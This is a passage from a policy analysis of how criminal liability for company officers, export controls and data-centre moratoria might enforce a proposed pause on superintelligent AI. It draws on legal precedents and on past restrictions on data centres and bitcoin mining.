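where *p* is the chance of going to prison, *y* is the number of years served, *V* is what the officer would pay to avoid one year in prison, and *g* is the officer's own gain from the breach. With a 25 per cent chance of serving four years, the left side is simply *V*. Suppose a forbidden model is worth £50 billion. A founder who owns 1 per cent of the company stands to gain £500 million and might take the risk. The head of computing, who might get a £2 million bonus, probably would not. The threat of prison is therefore likely to work best on salaried managers, and a founder cannot run a hundred thousand chips without them.

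### Four standards of fault

Criminal laws differ in how much a prosecutor must prove about an officer's state of mind, and personal intent is the most demanding standard. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which prosecutors use against chip smugglers, allows up to 20 years in prison for people who "willfully" break export rules, which generally means they knew they were acting illegally. A bill before the US Congress would apply the same standard and criminal penalties to anyone who exports AI technology to China.

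Intent is easiest to prove against the people closest to the work, because they write the code and the emails. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes over software it used to cheat American emissions tests on its diesel cars. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, received 40 months in prison. In 2018 prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time of the fraud, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

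British statutes often use a wider standard. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an officer is also guilty of the company's offence if it happened with the officer's consent or connivance, or because of the officer's neglect. Consent means knowing about the breach and agreeing to it, connivance means knowing about it and ignoring it, and neglect covers an officer who did not know but should have checked. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords upheld a director's conviction over the death of a worker whose dumper truck overturned. Lord Hope said a jury could easily infer neglect if the danger arose from work under the officer's control, but less easily the further the danger was from the officer's own duties.

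This standard applies only to senior people. In 1992 the Court of Appeal overturned the fire safety convictions of Francis Boal, who had been running Foyles bookshop in London while the general manager was on holiday. The judges held that a "manager" had to be someone with real power over company policy.

Legislators can also make officers vouch for facts in writing. After the collapse of Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a public company to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the officer did so wilfully. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial on this charge. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but Scrushy said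 his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An officer who has signed can't claim that the figures were somebody else's job, but the prosecutor still has to prove that the officer knew they were false.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine sets the least demanding standard for a prosecutor. It allows an American court to convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain offences, without proof that the officer knew about them. It began with the prosecution of Joseph Dotterweich, the head of a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or too weak. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that he could at least have found out about the danger, while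 the public was helpless.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court applied the doctrine to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Park was fined $250 after inspectors found rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. He said he had delegated the problem to capable staff, but he already knew of similar trouble in Philadelphia and so had reason to doubt that delegation was working. The Court held responsible officers to the "highest standard of foresight and vigilance", though it would excuse an officer who had been powerless to prevent the violation.

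Officers can also go to prison under the doctrine. In 2010, eggs from the Iowa company Quality Egg caused a salmonella outbreak that sickened thousands of people. Austin DeCoster, who owned the company, and his son Peter, its chief operating officer, pleaded guilty without admitting that they had known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison and a $100,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). One of the three judges dissented because he thought the Constitution required proof of a guilty mind to impose a prison term.

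### The British rules for senior bankers

British financial regulators have a civil version of officer liability, the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Senior managers at a bank need the regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original law would have required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators before that provision took effect.

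Penalties have been rare, and in the first seven years the regulators announced only two prominent fines on senior bankers. In 2018 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, was fined £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system five years earlier, which had locked up to 1.9 million customers out of their accounts. Abarca had relied too readily on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready.

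The regime may still have changed how managers behave. In a 2020 survey by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95 per cent of firms said it had improved individual conduct. They were answering their own regulator, so the figure is probably too high. But a manager with a written list of duties can see what to check before anything goes wrong, and an AI regulator could require similar lists at little cost.

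### Life imprisonment in the British draft

ControlAI's draft bill sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for an individual who develops, deploys or operates superintelligence. The same maximum applies to reckless development and to intentional work on automated AI research. An engineer in London who set up AI agents to design and run experiments without human approval of each stage could therefore face a life sentence even if the system never came close to superintelligence.

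The draft also applies to anyone who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence or takes part in work that contributes to it. Since a company counts as a person, this covers its executives, but it could also cover a technician who fitted the cooling pipes. Unlike the Health and Safety at Work Act, the draft does not restrict this kind of liability to senior officers.

To escape conviction under this defence, an individual must show three things:

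- no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence;
- no reasonable way of knowing that the activities might be part of one;
- all reasonable steps to avoid taking part.

A defendant who fails any one of these conditions loses the defence. A manager who discovered the forbidden work, argued against it and lost may therefore be unable to use the defence, because that manager knew about the work. Quitting at once would be safer for the manager than staying to stop the project, but an enforcer should want the manager to stay. Someone who took part innocently could also fail the last condition by not asking enough questions.

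British judges might soften the requirement to prove innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case in which the maximum sentence was also life, most of the Law Lords thought the accused should only have to raise evidence of his ignorance, and the prosecution should then have to disprove it. A court could read ControlAI's defence in the same way to protect the right to a fair trial. But if drafters relied on this, engineers would not know what they had to prove until somebody had been tried.

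When sentencing, a judge would have to consider how much control the offender had, whether they held senior authority, and whether they took steps to reduce the risk or cooperated with investigators. These factors make a long sentence for a junior employee unlikely, but they apply only after conviction. The draft sets lighter penalties for other conduct. Hiding information from the government or obstructing an inspector carries up to two years in prison, while ignoring the required precautions carries only a fine unless it also amounts to a more serious offence.

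ControlAI published the bill on 7 September 2026, a day before Sobel was due to introduce it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons quotes the definition of superintelligence in the bill before Parliament, which differs from ControlAI's earlier draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". The law firm reports that the penalties include large fines or imprisonment, but does not mention life terms or the defence. Both of these come from ControlAI's draft, and Parliament could change them.

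### Twenty years, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who attempt to violate or get around their ban or pause. Their summary calls this "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", without naming a statute. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the 20-year maximum would apply "in some cases".

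The obvious comparison is the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids people to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon without authority. Since 2004, its penalties have run from a minimum of 25 years to life, much harsher than the 20-year penalty the sponsors propose for building superintelligence. Two other federal laws are closer to the 20-year figure. One covers the unlawful possession or transfer of nuclear material when nobody dies as a result, and the other covers helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. The sponsors' comparison with nuclear crimes is therefore fair in general, though not for building a bomb.

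The maximum sentence is also a poor guide to the one a court will impose. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, offered to help an undercover agent posing as a Venezuelan official obtain a nuclear weapon. He pleaded guilty to several offences, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

The summary does not specify what an accused person must have known. If the statute didn't either, American courts would probably require some knowledge. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a gun owner knew his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. A court would be even less willing to impose 20 years on an officer who knew nothing about a training run. Congress could still use the responsible corporate officer doctrine for a lesser offence. It expressly named such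 officers in the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, though most criminal offences under those laws still require proof that somebody acted knowingly or negligently.

### A hidden expansion

Suppose the data centre moratorium is in force and Congress has added criminal penalties. The text from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office forbids "upgrading" existing AI data centres as well as building new ones. A company's site draws 35 megawatts and has an empty hall. The company's head of computing buys 5,000 H100s for about $160 million, has them installed in the hall, and records them as replacements for broken chips. The new chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 58 days.

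The site manager oversees the installation and knows the chips are additional. The chief executive approves the "repairs" without asking why they cost so much, then signs a declaration to the Energy Department that the site has not grown. An outside director, who does not work for the company, receives a report showing that the site's electricity use has risen by a fifth. A junior engineer connects the new servers. She has been told they are replacements, but she notices that nobody has removed any old ones.

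The table assumes that a court would treat filling the hall as upgrading, and that the false declaration is an offence like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley.

| Person | Personal intent | Consent, connivance or neglect | False certification | Responsible corporate officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site manager | Guilty, if aware of the ban | Perhaps too junior | Only if he helped arrange the false declaration | Guilty, if able to refuse the chips |
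| Head of computing | Guilty | Guilty through consent | Guilty, if he deliberately caused the false declaration | Guilty |
| Chief executive | Hard to prove | Probably guilty of neglect | Guilty only if he knew it was false | Probably guilty |
| Outside director | Not guilty | Weak case for neglect | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Junior engineer | Probably not guilty | Too junior | Not guilty | Not guilty |

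The chief executive's position depends most on the standard of liability. If the law requires personal intent, he can argue, as Scrushy did, that he trusted a subordinate, in this case his head of computing. Spending $160 million on repairs at one site would be strong evidence of neglect, since it would mean that thousands of chips had failed. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor would need to show only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the expansion and failed to do so.

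The outside director has a better excuse. A board can dismiss the chief executive, but a single member cannot order anyone to shut down a server. A rise in electricity use could also mean that the existing chips were busier. The case against the director would be much stronger if the company's auditors had written to the board asking where the new chips came from.

The British draft does not forbid expanding data centres, but applying its defence to the same facts shows how broadly it would impose liability. Because the engineer took part, she would have to show that she could not reasonably have known and that she had taken all reasonable steps. The absence of a pile of old servers could defeat her defence on both points. She would probably not be liable under the four standards in the table, and she had less power to stop the work than anyone else in the example.

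AI agents create a harder case. Suppose the head of computing had given an agent a budget and told it to keep the site running, and the agent had ordered the 5,000 chips by itself. Laura Gallagher, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says organisations will not be able to avoid responsibility "by simply blaming the technology", but she was discussing professional duties and civil claims. A criminal charge based on personal intent would probably fail, because nobody would have intended an expansion. A charge of neglect would fit better, because a prosecutor could ask why nobody had limited what the agent could buy. The responsible corporate officer doctrine would reach the officers who had the power to set that limit. As companies hand more decisions to AI, laws that depend on intent will cover fewer of those decisions.

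### Whether the threat deters

Evidence on punishing corporate offenders only modestly supports prison terms. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined dozens of earlier studies to compare how laws, punishments, regulatory measures such as inspections, and combinations of these affect offending by companies and individuals. Laws and punishments did not reliably reduce offending on their own. Regular inspections, especially with advice to the industry, were more promising, and combinations of measures had the most consistent effect.

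The review does not directly test the AI proposals. It covered many punishments besides prison for executives, and studies of companies that regulators chose to punish can confuse the effect of punishment with the reasons those companies were chosen. Still, it suggests that a 20-year maximum sentence would achieve little unless inspectors also visited the sites. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached a similar conclusion about ordinary crime in a 2013 review, which found that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence.

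Executives are unlikely to be punished personally. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined 306 settlements between American prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 34 per cent of the cases, and most of those charged were not top officers. If the authorities have a 51 per cent chance of catching and punishing a company, and they charge somebody in a third of those cases, the chance that anyone faces charges is about 17 per cent, and the chief executive's chance is lower.

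Prosecutors can raise these rates. Britain's Health and Safety Executive prosecuted 46 directors and senior managers in the year to March 2016, compared with 15 the year before, and courts gave 12 of them prison sentences. But safety inspectors visit workplaces and investigate deaths, so they often start with a known accident and a short list of people in charge. Investigators of a secret training run would first have to establish that it had happened.

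Prison, unlike a fine, also removes an offender from the work for a time, as He Jiankui's three-year sentence did. A ban from the industry could do the same without imprisonment. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers to misbranding it. They received no prison time, but the government later excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. In 2012 an appeals court found that the government had not properly explained the length of the exclusion. A ban on working in AI might frighten a researcher in his thirties almost as much as a short prison sentence, and judges might be more willing to impose it.

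### Who takes the blame

Critics fear that companies will sacrifice junior staff to protect senior executives, and the record gives this some support. In 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, received one year in prison for conspiring to break mine safety rules, the maximum for that offence. The mine's security chief received three years for lying to investigators and trying to have documents destroyed, and its superintendent received 21 months. Prosecutors worked their way up from subordinates to Blankenship, which is a normal way to build a case but can leave the subordinates with longer sentences.

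A law that names responsible officers in advance makes scapegoating harder, because the company cannot choose whom to blame after a violation. But the company could still give the title to a compliance manager who has no control over chips or budgets. Regulators could prevent this by requiring their approval for each appointment, as British regulators do for senior bankers, and approving only people who have the authority to stop work. They could also hold the chief executive responsible whenever the post is empty.

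Personal liability can also encourage officers to hide a breach. A chief executive who learns of an illegal run must either report a crime that might send him to prison or hope that nobody finds out. Harsher penalties make the outcome worse for him whether he reports the breach or is caught, so they do not clearly push him towards reporting. Standards based on knowledge also reward officers for not asking questions. Liability for neglect and the responsible corporate officer doctrine reduce that advantage because ignorance is no defence, but they give an executive who already knows about a breach no further reason to report it.

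Leniency for people who come forward is the best remedy for concealment. Under the US Justice Department's leniency policy for price-fixing, the first company to confess and cooperate can escape prosecution, along with employees who confess with it. After the department made the terms more generous and predictable in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Price-fixers race to report because each fears that another cartel member will confess first. A company that conceals its own training run has no partners who might report it, so AI rules would have to create the same pressure through rewards for informants and frequent inspections.

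Safety staff may leave, or refuse jobs that carry legal risk. They are also more exposed than most colleagues to the British draft, because a person hired to study dangerous abilities can hardly say that he could not have known about them. Information security had a similar debate after a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, in 2022 of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime after hackers stole the data of 57 million users and drivers. He received probation. Many security professionals said the case would discourage people from taking such jobs, but Sullivan's crime was to hide the theft, and a security chief who had reported it promptly would not have faced those charges.

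The endorsements of the American bill also suggest that some technical staff accept the risk of prosecution. According to ABC News, supporters include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who researches safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for the company. They may not be typical of their colleagues, and someone can support a ban on superintelligence without supporting every possible standard of fault. Clear protection for safety testing would probably keep more technical staff at work than a promise that prosecutors will use their discretion wisely.

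Insurance and company money can reduce what an officer pays. Delaware lets a company reimburse an officer's criminal fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. British law forbids a company to reimburse a director's criminal fine but lets it fund the director's legal defence, and the director must repay that money if convicted. Officers' insurance commonly covers defence costs too. No insurance can spare an officer a year in prison, though a company could promise a large payment afterwards. A statute could ban such payments and let a court recover bonuses earned from the forbidden work.

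An officer who lives abroad may be hard to prosecute. The British draft's rule about directing work in Britain applies to executives as well as parent companies, and a court can consider decisions about funding, staff and technical goals. An executive in California who approved a forbidden run in London could therefore commit an offence without entering Britain. But extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so the United States would be unlikely to extradite its citizen unless it had a similar law. Charges can still restrict an officer's travel. FBI agents arrested Oliver Schmidt, another Volkswagen manager, in Miami in 2017 as he was returning to Germany from a holiday, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison.

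Vague offences are the most serious of these problems, because better enforcement makes them worse. A company can pay lawyers to argue over whether a system is a "precursor" to superintelligence, but an engineer facing 20 years or life in prison may refuse any project near the boundary. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Supporters of a ban can reply that companies would exploit any precise limit by stopping just short of it. Legislators could address both concerns by reserving long prison terms for clear violations, such as knowingly exceeding a numerical limit or lying about it, and using suspension notices and fines in doubtful cases.

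### Rules that reach the people in control

If a pause includes personal liability, one named officer should be responsible for each large data centre and another for all training runs. Each officer should control the relevant budget and be able to switch the equipment off. Britain's Online Safety Act offers a limited precedent. When the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who will ensure that the answer is complete. That manager can be imprisoned if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure.

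Named officers should sign regular declarations about facts an inspector can check, such as the serial numbers of the chips on site, the site's peak power and the number of operations in each large training run. A prosecutor could not disprove a statement that the company "takes compliance seriously". Officers should also have to list the checks they made before signing, so that a chief executive who made none could not use ignorance as a defence. ControlAI's draft does not require a named individual to sign the returns from suppliers of computing capacity.

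Penalties could rise with fault. An officer who failed to prevent a breach might face a ban from the industry or up to a year in prison, while one who knowingly ordered it or signed a false declaration might face a much longer sentence. Legislators could keep the longest sentences for people who set out to build superintelligence. This would let prosecutors use the responsible corporate officer doctrine without asking a judge to impose a 20-year sentence on an officer who didn't know about the breach.

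Relief for self-reporting has to be available from the day the offences take effect. Under the British draft, the offences could apply for up to three months before ministers set up the schemes for self-reporting and whistleblowing. In that time, an engineer who discovered an accidental breach could face a life sentence. The draft sensibly requires proof of precautions for full immunity, but an officer who took too few precautions and then stopped the work and reported it should still get a shorter sentence than one who kept quiet. Otherwise, the people with the most dangerous breaches would have the least reason to report them.

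Junior staff need a defence that does not require them to prove what they could have known. A prosecutor should have to show that an employee without authority over the project knew it was illegal and chose to continue. An employee who promptly reported a suspicion, or refused to carry out an order, should have immunity even if the suspicion was wrong. ControlAI's draft gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which covers enforcement, but the main offences are in two other parts. Parliament would need to extend the immunity to those offences before a junior engineer could safely rely on it.

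## Preventing the work from moving elsewhere

A company officer who would go to prison for ordering a training run in Virginia might be free to order the same run in Malaysia. Since 2019, several governments have restricted data centres or cryptocurrency mining without controlling either activity in neighbouring jurisdictions. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much AI work a pause would push elsewhere.

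### Data centres around Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its land and electricity supply. The government stopped releasing state land for them while it reviewed the industry. In 2021 the country had more than 70 data centres with a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, according to *Written reply to PQ on data centres* by the trade minister, Gan (2022). Since the pause ended in 2022, Singapore has let operators add capacity only by competing for small allocations. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that four operators shared 80 megawatts in 2023 and four shared 200 megawatts in August 2026.

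The Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water from Singapore, had only 10 megawatts of data centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By February 2024 DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500, including sites still planned or under construction. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion and reports plans to reach 7,000 megawatts, eight times the state's current capacity. That implies nearly 900 megawatts are already running, almost as much as Singapore had in 2021.

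Singapore's pause gave Johor's data centre industry its start, but it did not cause all of the growth. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and much of the building came after the pause, during an AI boom that Singapore could not have accommodated anyway. Johor is now turning some projects away too. It banned two very water-intensive types of data centre in late 2025, and an analyst at the property firm Savills told reporters that Thailand was getting more enquiries.

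In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator never declared a pause, but the conditions were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*. The freeze around Dublin lasted until December 2025. Even so, data centres across Ireland used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 91 per cent more than in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. Existing sites could keep adding servers, and developers who already had connection agreements could keep building. Yearly growth slowed, however, from 31 per cent in 2022 to 10 per cent in 2025.

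Business Post's *Cabinet row sparked by surge in data centre gas requests* reports that other developers sought gas connections so that they could build their own power plants. By early 2024, eleven data centres had contracts for gas and five of those were connected, according to figures given to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2024). Most of these sites probably had grid electricity too, according to an answer from the previous year (Oireachtas, 2023). Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* reports that the rules that ended the freeze require new data centres to install enough generation or batteries to meet their full demand.

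Amsterdam lost more of its growth. In July 2019 the city and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer banned new data centres without warning, and a year later they lifted the ban in designated areas. DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* cites a Dutch industry report that international demand fell sharply and moved to other parts of Europe. In 2023 Amsterdam added only 62 megawatts, less than London, Frankfurt, Paris or even Dublin. Edgar van Essen, who runs a local data centre company, said that the two municipalities made up less than a fifth of the Amsterdam market, but that foreign investors saw headlines that Amsterdam was closed and went elsewhere.

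Amsterdam later tightened its data center rules again. NL Times' *Amsterdam not allowing any more data centers in the municipality* (2025) reports that the city will allow no new sites or expansions, except for four earlier applications, and will reconsider in 2030. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield (2026) puts the Amsterdam market's operational capacity at 852 megawatts and finds growth shifting elsewhere in Europe.

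### Bitcoin mining in China and New York

Bitcoin miners run computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, and the owner of the machine that guesses correctly earns new coins. Researchers measure the industry by its hashrate, the total number of guesses its machines make each second. According to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), which reports data gathered at the University of Cambridge, China had 75.5 per cent of the world's hashrate in September 2019. That share had fallen by about half before the Chinese government banned mining in mid-2021.

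After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, world hashrate fell 38 per cent in June, roughly China's whole share at the time, and declared mining in China dropped to almost nothing in July and August. Miners shipped machines abroad. Between April and August, the American share of the world total rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world total was almost back to its level before the ban by December and set a record in February 2022. Kazakhstan lost some of its gain because power cuts led its government to raise taxes on miners and pursue unregistered ones.

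China's recorded share of mining also recovered, jumping to 22.3 per cent in September 2021 and remaining at 21.1 per cent the following January. The Cambridge researchers doubt that so much equipment could have restarted in one month. They think many miners had never stopped, and had used software over the summer to make their machines appear to be in other countries. Underground miners used off-grid electricity and scattered their machines over many small sites.

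Four years after the ban, China had 14 per cent of world bitcoin mining, according to an industry index quoted in Channels TV's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds* (2025). The index is not directly comparable with the Cambridge figures. But the computing used for mining worldwide had grown about fivefold since the ban, so 14 per cent was more than China's miners had used when mining was legal.

New York tried a much narrower restriction in November 2022, when Governor Hochul signed a two-year pause on new and renewed air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that house bitcoin mines. New York had about 10 per cent of American mining at the end of 2021, but the law exempted mines that drew power from the grid and plants that had already applied for permits. The best known of these plants was Greenidge Generation's in the Finger Lakes, which the state denied a permit renewal in 2022 under a separate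 climate law. Greenidge kept mining while it fought the decision, and a judge let it continue in November 2024, according to *New York judge rejects state efforts to shutter bitcoin mine* (Offenhartz, 2024). A year later the state renewed the permit for five years (The Energy Mag, *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine*, 2025). It is unclear how much other mining the pause kept out of New York.

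The law also required a study of mining's environmental effects by November 2023. Eleven months after that deadline, the state had still not finished it, according to *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), by the campaign group Earthjustice. The mining moratorium was due to expire even if the study was unfinished, but Hochul's 2026 order on data centres lasts until a similar study is complete, so a delay would prolong the pause.

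| Restriction | What stopped | What moved | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019–22 | New data centres | Part of the growth, to Johor | 280 megawatts allocated since 2023 |
| Dublin, 2021–25 | New grid connections | Some developers turned to gas | Connections, for sites with their own power |
| Amsterdam, 2019–20 and since 2023 | New data centres | International demand, to other European cities | Limited building after 2020 |
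| China, mining, since 2021 | Nearly all declared mining for two months | Machines, mainly to the US and Kazakhstan | About a fifth of world mining within months |
| New York, mining, 2022–24 | Some new air permits | Unknown | Permits available again |

None of these governments was trying to reduce the world's computing. Singapore and Amsterdam wanted to save land and power, and both did fairly well at that.

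Bitcoin mining is also easier to move than AI development. The network pays out the same number of coins however many machines are running, so when Chinese miners switched off, each remaining machine earned more. Each mining machine works independently, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. But rivals can also take the customers of an AI company that pauses, and a company that cannot build at home can rent chips abroad without shipping anything.

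### One state, one country or two

A pause in one American state would probably displace nearly all the training it prevented. Some cloud services need to be close to their users, which is partly why Singapore's excess demand moved nearby, but a training run can happen wherever there is enough power. A developer refused in New York can build in Pennsylvania or Texas. The pause would delay AI development by some months while the developer found another site and waited for a grid connection. If many states paused together, the delay would be longer, because places with spare power are already scarce. Cushman & Wakefield blame power shortages, limited grid connections and slow permits for holding back construction in Europe.

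A national pause can apply beyond the country's borders, because a country can regulate its own companies and citizens abroad. The United States did this in October 2022, when new export rules barred Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a licence. Within days, the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A pause could likewise forbid American companies and residents to carry out or pay for a banned training run in any country. It could not bind foreign companies or an American researcher's foreign colleagues.

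How long a pause by the United States alone would keep the frontier still depends mainly on how far behind the Chinese developers are. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best model anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Suppose that American developers stop completely. If the gap is *g* months and Chinese developers advance at a fraction *s* of the frontier's earlier pace, they catch up after:

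*g* ÷ *s* months

| Chinese pace during the pause | 3-month gap | 7-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the frontier's earlier pace | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 28 months |

Chinese companies would probably progress more slowly, because they have fewer chips and some of their progress comes from studying American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of training on its models' answers, and if American companies paused, they would produce nothing new to copy. American companies also have stronger models than they have released, which makes the true gap longer, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. But Chinese developers might speed up if customers, investors and researchers moved to them. A standstill of three months to a year seems most likely, with a few months more if the American lead is larger than it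 looks.

Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in November 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months. They thought a pause by the United States and China together, without global enforcement, would last a couple of years before the next country caught up. That estimate may now be too long, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and build on it. But a third country would still need chips to go much further, and the countries that design and make the best ones are mostly American allies.

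### The proposed export ban

The data centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would restrict hardware exports to stop companies from moving their projects abroad. Under the U.S. Senate's official text, the Commerce Secretary would have to block shipments of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for use in AI data centres or large-scale training in any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands. The ban would also cover goods resold from one foreign country to another or transferred within a country. It would take effect on the day the bill became law.

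The comparison is with the laws Congress must pass before the American pause can end, which include requirements for government approval of AI products and union jobs at data centres. A country that copied the American moratorium on data centres word for word would therefore fail the test. The European Union would probably fail too, since its AI Act lets developers release most products without government approval. The United States itself has no such laws, so the bill would at first close almost every market.

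The ban would make it difficult for an American developer to move a planned data centre to Johor. It would not affect chips already there, and the bill does not forbid an American company to rent them over the internet. The ban also depends on other countries' cooperation. Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the United States controls many sales through rules that cover foreign goods made with American technology. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might resist rules that barred them from buying chips they help to make. If the sponsors rewrote the test to admit any country with an equivalent pause, those governments would have a reason to adopt one.

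### What smugglers have got past export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied many. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If each were as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips working together could perform 10^25 operations in about two days.

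Court cases show how chip smuggling works. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, enough to buy about 5,000 H100s. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. His offence carries up to ten years in prison. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian buyer that had purchased about $2.5 billion worth. Prosecutors allege that the men set out dummy servers to fool inspectors checking that the real ones were still there. The same trick could work under a pause if inspectors count servers without checking serial numbers and switching the machines on.

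Prison sentences for export violations have been well below the legal maximum. Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer in Los Angeles, received five years and three months in 2021 for a scheme to send chips with military uses to China. Companies usually pay financial penalties. In 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, pleaded guilty to selling to a Chinese military university and agreed to pay about $140 million, roughly 3 per cent of its yearly revenue.

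Chinese companies would surely have bought far more chips if they could have done so openly, so the smuggling figures do not prove that export controls failed. But a pause has to meet a higher standard than a trade restriction. Slowing a rival's purchases is useful even if a tenth of the chips get through, whereas 140,000 missing chips would be enough for a training run that exceeds any of the proposed limits.

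The bill's near-total ban might be easier to police than the present rules in one way. Smugglers can now buy chips lawfully in a country such as Malaysia and then divert them, and a ban on all such sales would end those lawful purchases. But governments that now help American investigators would have less reason to do so if they could no longer get chips legally themselves. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

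The US government's commitment to the controls has varied. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Hsu's guilty plea and described the chips as important to national security. The same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the two chip models in the case, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent of the revenue.

### MIRI's coalition

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to run the controls together. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would carry out the daily work. Intelligence agencies and police in member countries would find existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones.

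To encourage countries to join, the coalition would offer members security benefits and access to AI for permitted uses. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and outsiders would face export controls on both chips and the machines that make them. If an outsider started working towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would try diplomacy first, then impose economic sanctions and visa bans. After that, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project.

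Those words could cover a cyberattack or a military strike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The draft agreement includes a process for settling disputes first, so that members would need such measures less often. The threat of force would be most credible against a small country with one large site, and far less credible against Russia or India, which have nuclear weapons, or against a country whose chips were spread across a hundred buildings.

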